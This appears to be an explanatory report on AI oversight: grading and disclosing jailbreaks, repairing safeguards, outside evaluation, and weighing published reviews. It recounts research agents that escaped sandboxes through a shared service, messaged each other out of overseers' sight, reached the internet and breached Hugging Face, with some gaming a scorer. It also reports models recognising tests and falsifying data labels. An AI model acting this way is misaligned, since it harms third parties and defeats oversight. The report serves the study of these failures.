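Anthropic argued that the Fable 5 flaw was minor. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It then published a draft severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

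- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily could an attacker learn the technique?

The scores add up to a grade from 0 to 4, and each grade is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A zero on the first question makes the grade zero. Otherwise, graders may raise the calculated grade but not lower it.

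Because grades depend on a comparison with existing tools, a grade can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell when no other tool could would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Grading this way is sensible for deciding what to repair first, but if several companies' models share a weakness, each company could cite the others' models to justify a low grade for its own.

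Graders can also underestimate a flaw by looking at it alone. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, the US government's testing body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that it at first thought were useless to attackers. CAISI later found that an attacker could combine them with another kind of attack to control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Anthropic's draft therefore lets graders raise a grade when one flaw makes another more dangerous.

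Developers usually grade the severity of reported flaws themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that this gives developers a reason to understate a flaw, because companies like to report that their models withstood outside testing. They want developers to publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, and writes that companies listen to its findings but contest their severity and decide alone when to make repairs.

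### A repair that covers more than one example

The quickest repair is to block the example in the report, but attackers may still get through with a small variation. The developer has to decide how much similar behaviour to block as well, and a wider block stops more legitimate work.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had made a deeper repair in 2025, after government testers found a universal jailbreak that its classifiers missed. It restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, according to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

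A successful repair may be weak evidence that a model will resist other attacks, as OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 shows. The company spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI reported that the best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks before extra protections were added and on none afterwards. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks of the same model in every round of its own testing.

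### Testing the repair

A conventional software exploit often works every time under the right conditions, so a tester can check a repair by trying the exploit once more. AI flaws are less predictable, so a retest needs repeated attempts. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent succeeded about half the time, so five failures in a row would be fairly good evidence that a repair had helped. For an attack that works one time in ten, similar evidence would take about 29 straight failures. Testers can't tell how many attempts are enough without knowing the original success rate.

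The person who found a vulnerability is a good choice to test the repair because they know which variations to try. The Miami Herald reports that CAISI, a government body, independently tested and approved Fable 5's new safeguards before the government lifted its controls on 30 June.

A retest can also fail for practical reasons. In April 2026, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and OpenAI said it updated its safeguards several times in response. According to The Decoder, a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from verifying how well the final set-up worked, so the public had no outside measurement of the changes' effect.

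Even a well-repaired fault can return when a developer trains a new model or relaxes a filter. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrongly refused far fewer harmless biology requests than GPT-5.5. But on the most severe requests, 94.3% of its responses were not unsafe, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. These figures cover the models' own refusals, without the filters around them.

Developers can guard against this by keeping old attacks and running them on each new model, which is called regression testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company did this for GPT-6 Astra. Separately, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards still have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

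### Who hears about it, and when

In software security, someone who finds a vulnerability usually tells the affected company privately and waits a few months before publishing the details. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as an intermediary in this process since 1988. It receives reports, coordinates repairs among the affected companies and helps publish advisories afterwards.

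AI companies can sometimes move much faster than this. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for all its customers at once. OpenAI repaired the two ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day, and Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 took less than three weeks.

But it's harder to know when a flaw is fixed. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Someone who finds a flaw may never publish it if they wait for a complete repair, but publishing the full technique on a fixed date may help attackers use it against a safeguard that still fails sometimes.

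The same technique may also work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (May 2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, called universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". If one company finishes its repair in a week and another takes three months, publishing the technique after the first repair endangers the second company's users. Waiting for every company to finish lets the slowest one determine the publication date. Coordination is harder still for models that anyone can download, because their developers can't update copies that people already have.

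Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or after a set period, while the full prompts and harmful outputs stay confidential. This separation makes a fixed deadline more practical, because a company could not delay the public summary by leaving the flaw open, and attackers would learn that a weakness existed but not how to use it. When no repair is likely soon, there is more reason to withhold the technique, but also more reason to warn governments and other developers at once. Anthropic's draft allows a higher grade in that situation.

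FLARE-AI lets a finder send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies, including CERT. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to send the warnings, grade flaws, set the waiting period and publish how long each repair took. CNAS would give much of this work to CAISI and the National Security Agency. Government bodies have the authority to make companies respond, but after the Fable 5 suspension, some finders may hesitate to report a modest flaw to an agency that could take a product offline.

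### What the government institutes found

The work of UK AISI and CAISI provides the best public record of outsiders finding flaws and developers repairing them, though most of that record comes from the developers' own accounts.

| Work | Flaws found | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI with OpenAI, May to August 2025 | More than a dozen detailed reports on safeguards against biological misuse | Changes to the product, to enforcement and to classifier training, with meetings about once a week |
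| CAISI with OpenAI, July 2025 | Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Within one business day |
| Both institutes with Anthropic, reported September 2025 | A range of weaknesses in classifiers, including universal jailbreaks | Patches, better detection and one redesign; Anthropic gave no repair times |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.5, April 2026 | A universal jailbreak for cyber requests | Several updates; the institute could not verify the final version |
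| UK AISI on GPT-5.6, before its 2026 launch | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported ones by launch; the institute expects to find similar ones |

Looking back on 2025, UK AISI said its biological work with the two companies had found "dozens of vulnerabilities". It judged that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger over the summer. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

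Progress elsewhere has been uneven. UK AISI also compared two models released six months apart and found that one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request. But according to the UK government's summary of the same research, the safeguards of every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. The cyber results of 2026 suggest that improvements in one area may not carry over to another.

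The times in the table probably understate how long a criminal would need. For GPT-5.6, the institute could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In 2025 OpenAI also switched off automatic account bans for the testers. These conditions help experts find flaws before attackers do, so a quick success under them does not show that the public product is easy to break.

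Companies and outsiders can also describe the same model differently. CNAS reports, citing the Fable 5 model card, that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both can be true only if UK AISI's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. A shared grading scale would make such differences easier to interpret.

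### Researchers without a contract

Most people who come across a flaw have no agreement with the developer. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* that 36% of 264 AI vendors offered no way to report a flaw, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Many researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they hadn't heard of the reporting channels that do exist. Only three of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey accepted anonymous reports.

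OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties that pay people for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them from discussing even repaired flaws without its consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the agreements don't clearly allow a participant to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

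Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has much better disclosure terms. Anyone can submit a finding without a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. However, the programme pays nothing, so a researcher who needs the money may still prefer a restrictive bounty or a buyer on the black market.

Other companies offer less. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, arguing that repairing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons in its products, but these have no place to describe a method. Google's argument fits deep weaknesses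 like the one that made Anthropic restructure its safeguards, but the Fable 5 classifier shows that developers can deal with some reported techniques in weeks. Even when a repair takes longer, that is a poor reason to refuse the report.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI thought bounties could be useful. Anthropic has found that public bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle flaws, so neither is a good substitute for the other.

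### Legal protection for good-faith testing

To test a safeguard, a researcher has to ask for something the developer's usage policy forbids. The developer could then close the researcher's account or take legal action. Many companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to pursue people who report security flaws in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this promise may not cover jailbreaks, which companies often exclude from their security programmes. Anthropic, for instance, thanks good-faith researchers in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, but the policy is about the security of the company's systems and data.

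Protection would put independent researchers closer to the position of the government testers. OpenAI switched off account bans for UK AISI, but it may suspend an ordinary user who makes the same repeated attempts. As companies get better at detecting misuse, independent testing becomes riskier for researchers. Some will keep quiet about what they find, and others will post it on social media before the developer can respond.

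Attackers might claim the same protection, and their requests can look identical to a researcher's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models. Account bans are also a working safeguard. UK AISI viewed OpenAI's biological protections favourably partly because a ban was likely, so a rule that shielded anyone who claimed to be doing research would weaken those protections.

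A narrower rule could avoid much of this. CyberUp Campaign's *The question of defining good faith security research*, which covers computer security in general, includes an intention to improve security in its criteria for good faith. Intentions are easy to claim, so a safe harbour for AI testing should depend mainly on conduct. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly and privately, generate no more harmful material than they need to prove a flaw, and share none of that material. The safe harbour would protect the testing but not any use of what the model produced.

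Developers would also find it easier to tell researchers from attackers if researchers registered before they began testing. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would check the identity of everyone who submits a flaw, and it could also handle registration. Registration would exclude people who want to remain anonymous, so developers would still need a channel for anonymous reports, even if they don't promise legal protection to the people who use it.

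## What testing and review leave uncovered

Developers can fix only the flaws that someone finds, and even careful reviewers can miss the worst ones. They may examine the wrong system, start their review after the harm has happened, or see a model behave well only because it recognises the test. Some companies give few outsiders access before a release, and some kinds of harm get little outside attention at any company.

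### True findings that mislead about a company

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the company that runs it. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models illustrates three of them.

The riskiest system may be one that no outsider examined. A developer keeps many models at once, including unfinished checkpoints, research models and versions for particular customers. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, a page listing the group's tests, has an entry for GPT-5.6 Sol dated 9 July 2026. Apollo had found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. The attack on Hugging Face began the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a different model of similar scale, which the company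 used only for internal research. Sol agents played a smaller part, copying some private test data into a public dataset. Apollo may have been right about Sol, but its finding was not a reason to feel reassured about OpenAI as a whole.

A company can also change a system after the test. Filters, tools, memory and standing instructions all affect what a model does, and the company can alter them without retraining it. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters in August 2026, earlier measurements of what the filters blocked no longer described the product. Only a new test could show whether the new settings were safe. The tested version may also differ from the public one from the start. OpenAI, for example, lowers safeguards for some outside cyber tests to measure a model's underlying ability. UK AISI suggests testing again after significant changes, such as connecting a model to web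 search or letting customers fine-tune it. It also suggests retesting when outside developers release tools that increase what a model can do, even if the company has changed nothing.

Components that look safe when tested separately can be unsafe when combined. OpenAI ran most of its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a model can do. Many of these had no internet access and no way for agents to communicate. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, and agents found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that around 1,200 agents were on this message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. A reviewer testing one agent in one sandbox would not have seen what hundreds could do by sharing what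 they found.

Finally, a company's product may be secure while its internal files are poorly protected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and obtained credentials for several internal systems. OpenAI reported that the breach did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. A review limited to the public product could have praised its logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring without examining the company's cloud infrastructure or internal credentials. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have already lost AI research secrets to theft.

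Reviewing the whole company would fully close these gaps, but it requires the higher assurance levels, which no review has yet reached. In the meantime, reviewers can list the systems they did not examine and the assumptions behind each conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want a finding to expire automatically when one of its key assumptions stops being true. A report on Fable 5's filters, for example, could state that it applies only until Anthropic changes them.

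### Harm before the final checkpoint

The Hugging Face breach began in training, about two months before OpenAI's security staff understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices some message activity and forbidden internet access |
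| 5 July | After an outage caused by the agents, OpenAI opens a security incident and later rebuilds the shared service, which happens to erase the messages |
| 8 July | Cybersecurity tests have resumed, and agents set up a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the activity; it makes the connection to Hugging Face and discloses its involvement |

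Apollo Research is right that outside tests of final checkpoints could not have caught the incident. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so no such test would have been due.

Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. The leaders who responded to the July outage did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May, and even a perfect test of the model would not have revealed that communication failure.

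Ordinary capability tests had given some warning. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, had expected frontier models to be capable of such an attack, based on expert assessments and cyber benchmarks. The tests had not shown that agents would carry one out without being asked, or that OpenAI's controls would fail to stop them.

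Models may also have fewer protections inside a company than outside it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers who have written with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". OpenAI had a legitimate reason to reduce safeguards in its cybersecurity tests, but weaker internal safeguards mean that a model may be most dangerous when the fewest outsiders can see it.

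Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes an alternative in which outsiders test intermediate checkpoints, inspect training data, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. A model with harmful aims can escape detection at the end of training only if it chooses well when to act on them and testers cannot follow its reasoning. At an earlier checkpoint, the same model might have those aims but not yet the skill to hide them.

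A developer that sees alarming reasoning in a model may respond by adding training examples in which the reasoning looks better. Each change may be sensible, but many of them together can have much the same effect as penalising bad reasoning directly. A reviewer who saw only the final model would not know how many such changes the developer had made.

OpenAI's analysis gives this proposal some support. In a training run that contributed to the model responsible for the breach, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common, and so did severe cases of forbidden communication between agents. Outsiders comparing checkpoints might have noticed the rise. However, OpenAI measured the rise with monitors it had improved after the breach, when it knew what to look for. Apollo, which plans to carry out such assessments, is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training.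 A practical advantage is that reviewers could work while training continues, without delaying a release.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory waiting period. A developer would register a digital fingerprint of each new checkpoint with an auditor. Staff could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed time had passed, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90. This would give reviewers a chance to find problems before the company relied on the model for its own work. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because it exempts further training and safety tests, where the breach began, so the tests themselves also need to be well contained and monitored.

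The embedded pilots that followed in the autumn bring outsiders in earlier, but even inside a company they may still miss something important. After the breach, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, plus 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. If they had worked eight-hour days and split the messages and files equally, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file and no time for the transcripts.

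Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the researchers investigating the attack relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in it. They did not believe this agent had deceived them but could not confirm that it hadn't. Their investigation also concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although the first signs dated from May. Embedded evaluators will need tools that can search large records without depending on the models under investigation.

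### When a model recognises the test

During the breach, some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the answers to their test. They had read the test's public code and believed the scoring also checked how they got the answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the extra attacks gained them nothing. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios she was surprised by how obsessively the agents thought about the scorer.

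Models that reason this closely about how a test will judge them may also recognise a test of their honesty or obedience. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), the head of Apollo Research reported that awareness of being tested had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

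*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to do so. The difference matters because testers often measure awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, and this count misses models that could recognise the test but don't mention it.

An example with invented figures shows how a model's awareness of being tested affects the strength of a good result as evidence. Suppose testers initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. A well-aligned model always passes their test. A misaligned model always passes if it recognises the test, but only 20% of the time if it doesn't.

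| How often a misaligned model recognises the test | Its chance of passing | Suspicion after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 2.2% |
| Half the time | 60% | 6.3% |
| Always | 100% | 10% |

In the first row, the calculation is (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.022. In the last row, a pass doesn't change the probability the testers started with. Repeating the test doesn't help if the model recognises it every time.

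In a result dated 13 October 2026, Apollo found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less often than its predecessors but mentioned being tested significantly more often. The second finding reduced Apollo's confidence that the model's behaviour had really improved. When Apollo asked the model whether it was in an evaluation, it greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" and reasoned about being honest both in its chain-of-thought and in its final answer.

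Argon also scored near the maximum, and above humans, on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, so Apollo became less confident about the limits of what the model could do. METR's reassuring conclusions about earlier models had relied heavily on such limits. For Argon, the evidence about both ability and behaviour weakened at the same time. The chain of thought was also a less reliable check, because the model sometimes wrote it as though for an audience.

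None of this shows that Argon was misaligned. A model can notice a test and still behave the same way elsewhere, and a model that remarks on the test is at least doing so openly. After finding that reinforcement learning made models seek reward more, Apollo had suggested another possibility in July 2026, that models which misbehave less may just be getting better at doing whatever they believe the grader wants.

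The same difficulty affected Apollo's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a roughly 200-fold drop. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41–51% of samples, and Apollo had only three days with the model and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

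Testers could learn more by directly altering a model's awareness of being tested and measuring how much its behaviour changes. Doing this well may require access to the model's internal workings, and Apollo Research argues that evaluation awareness is a reason to give outsiders deeper access. Developers could also test models in settings copied from real work, which are harder to recognise as tests. Fewer mentions of tests by a model would not be enough to show success, since it might still recognise them without saying so.

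### Which companies let outsiders in

Outside testing before release is concentrated among a few developers. Apollo's list has 18 entries from August 2024 to October 2026, 13 of them for OpenAI. The table shows these entries alongside grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June.

| Developer | Entries in Apollo Research's list | Risk-assessment grade from the Future of Life Institute |
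|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | C+ |
| Anthropic | 3, including one model Apollo declined to assess formally | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | C+ |
| Meta | 1 | D+ |
| xAI | None | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | None | F |

One evaluator's list understates the amount of outside testing. METR and the UK and US institutes, for example, have worked with some of the leading developers. The grades cover companies' internal tests and bug bounties as well as access for outsiders, and they depend partly on what companies disclose. A developer that tests carefully but publishes nothing could therefore get a low grade. Even so, both columns show the same broad gap between four large American developers and the rest.

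Nationality explains only part of that gap. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave failing overall grades to an American company (xAI), a Chinese one (DeepSeek) and a European one (Mistral). Mistral came last even though the European Union is a leader in AI safety regulation. The three Chinese developers in the index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had not published full safety frameworks. But the reviewers found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and Alibaba relatively open about its models' tendency to misbehave.

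Researchers can study open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, without the developer's permission. They can also inspect these models' internal workings, which developers of closed models rarely allow. Apollo published research on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October 2026, although Z.ai does not appear in Apollo's list of tests for developers' system cards.

This freedom usually begins only after release, when the developer can no longer recall the copies people have. Outsiders also learn little from the files about how the developer trained the model or what happened while staff were using it internally. For open-weight models, outsiders have the most to gain from testing before release. A developer that delays publishing the files for a few weeks can still act on what they find, whereas after release it can mostly just apply the findings to its next model.

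### Which harms get less attention

Coverage also varies by type of harm. Brundage and colleagues divide the risks an audit should cover into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and "emergent social phenomena". The last group includes emotional dependence on chatbots, psychosis linked to their use, and conversations that encourage self-harm. Company policies and the EU's code of practice cover these social risks only in part, and the main Californian and New York laws on frontier AI leave them out. All of these policies and rules fully cover information security.

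Developers' reports show a similar emphasis. The chapter on misuse in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, with a section on independent external testing for each of the three. Manipulation overlaps with emotional harm, but a user can become dependent on a chatbot that nobody designed or instructed to manipulate them.

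One reason for the imbalance is that capability thresholds come from scenarios with mass casualties or a loss of control over AI. These scenarios don't cover conversations that each harm one person, however many there are. Weapons and hacking are also easier to test for than dependence, which may develop over months and look much like satisfaction in a single conversation. Testers can't ethically try to make vulnerable people dependent to measure the effect, so they need long-term studies or records of real use. These raise privacy problems and don't fit into a week of testing before launch.

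Putting catastrophic risks first is reasonable because one successful attack could kill a great many people. But reviewers can study harm to chatbot users from reported cases instead of hypothetical scenarios. The Future of Life Institute notes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, which allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. Although these are allegations rather than findings, reviewers can use them to identify specific failures to look for. They could begin with simulated conversations lasting many sessions, then ask for privacy-protected figures on how often the same failures occur in real conversations.

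Even Brundage's broad categories leave out some consequences of AI, such as people losing skills because they rely on it, economic disruption, and society's greater vulnerability to power cuts as more services depend on AI. A review of one company could hardly measure these effects, since they arise from how everyone uses the technology.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Two teams that search the same system separately can produce a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals they can't see all at once, and software engineers have applied it to faults in code.

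Suppose team A finds 12 flaws and team B finds 10, of which 4 are the same. Team B found 4 of team A's 12, or one third. If it found a third of all the flaws, its 10 discoveries imply a total of 30:

12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together, the teams found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws. The estimate is therefore that 12 remain undiscovered.

With such small numbers, luck strongly affects the estimate. If the teams had shared 3 flaws, the estimated total would have been 40, with 21 unfound. If they had shared 5, it would have been 24, with 7 unfound. If they had shared none, the formula would have given no estimate. The result is more useful as a warning that many flaws may remain than as a count.

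The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, that the system stays the same, and that a flaw found by one team is no more likely to be found by the other. The teams must also agree on what counts as the same flaw, which is hard when two jailbreaks differ mainly in wording.

The estimate is too low when the teams search in similar ways. Suppose both use the same public list of jailbreak techniques, and 8 of the flaws they find are the same, instead of 4. The formula now gives 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, and the teams have found 14 different flaws, so only one seems to be missing. More overlap lowers the estimate, even when the teams overlap only because they looked in the same places.

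Independent teams can have a similar problem if some flaws are much easier to find than others. For example, a system might have 20 easy flaws and 40 hard ones, and each team might have a 50% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds 12 flaws, and about 5 of those are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 28, less than half the true 60. Nearly all the shared discoveries are easy flaws, so they provide little information about how many hard ones remain.

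Dividing the work between teams creates the opposite problem. If one team tests only biology and the other only cybersecurity, they will find almost none of the same flaws, and the estimate will be far too high. To get a useful estimate, a developer should give both teams the same scope but choose people who use different methods. Each team should record its findings before the two compare notes. The developer could also calculate separate estimates for flaws that are easy to find and flaws that are hard to find.

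Even a well-designed estimate covers only flaws that the teams had some chance of finding. If OpenAI had hired two excellent teams to test GPT-5.6 Sol through its public interface, neither they nor a third team with the same access could have found the message board that agents were using inside the company.

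## Judging whether a published review can be trusted

Most people who read an outside review can't repeat the work or see the records behind it. They can still judge how far to trust it by asking seven questions:

1. What claim did the reviewers test?
2. What did they see?
3. What does the published version leave out?
4. Who paid?
5. Who could stop publication?
6. What result would have counted against the developer?
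7. How long does the finding stay valid?

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is a useful test case because METR had unusually deep access and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. The same day, METR published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report.

### The claim METR tested

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR itself reached a narrower conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with clear instructions and answers that can be graded) at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was unsure how well this would carry over to more open-ended work.

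The claim also doesn't mean that AI doubled the speed of research. Anthropic's progress could have sped up for other reasons, such as hiring, so METR estimated AI's share separately and guessed that it was perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 2 times, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 / 1.2).

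In the companion review, METR tested whether Anthropic was right that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who heard only about this agreement would be much more reassured than someone who heard only about the doubling.

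### What METR saw

METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, records of computing power and staffing, staff surveys, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

Anthropic told METR when each model had become available to most employees, so METR could place models that never reached the public on the same timeline as those that did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could explain the data as a single jump when the first Mythos model appeared. Including the internal models made a lasting change of pace a more likely explanation and raised the estimated pace from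 about 1.7 times the old rate, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

METR worked from records and interviews. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so its estimate depends on benchmark scores that Anthropic produced. If Anthropic had, for example, given its newer models more attempts at each task, METR would have needed to spot this in the records.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa give several versions of the result:

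| Basis of the estimate | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The 95% range in the first row covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the second row is a better guide to what the benchmarks can establish. The lower figure in the third row could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

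The overall judgement wasn't unanimous, though most of the team shared it.

### What Anthropic left out

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research much quicker, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa quotes it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated that research had not yet doubled in speed.

METR had read the private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought it would have been more informative for Anthropic to describe the result as roughly two than as less than two.

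The public statement was literally consistent with 1.97, but nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. A team working at 1.97 times its normal speed finishes in one year what would otherwise take it two years less 11 days. If the indicator's error had a standard deviation of 0.2, which would be very good for this kind of measurement, the true value would have about a 44% chance of being above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which lowers that chance, but it still told the public much less about its doubts than it had written down privately.

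For the November assessment, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table describing the evidence it had seen but couldn't discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This lets readers see which conclusions they can check.

| METR's conclusion | Public support | Redacted support |
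|---|---|---|
| Progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled | Benchmark trend and alternative analyses | A wide range of other evidence |
| AI accounts for most of the current acceleration | Informal staff polls and some remarks from interviews | METR's main reasons |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | Little beyond METR's statement | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

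Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason was that the details could speed up its rivals. This is a serious concern, since publishing a method for faster AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the report from everyone outside the company. A legislature could read it in confidence, as Byrne has requested for his committee, and Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena it. A second qualified reader could tell the public whether METR's conclusions followed from the hidden evidence.

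### Who paid

METR took no fee from Anthropic, only free tokens. Chan and Huamani report that donations fund its work.

The prospect of a job can influence a reviewer as much as fees can. One member of METR's team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This reduces the risk that one person's interests shaped the result, but a colleague checking an analysis may not notice which questions the analyst chose not to pursue.

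### Who could stop publication

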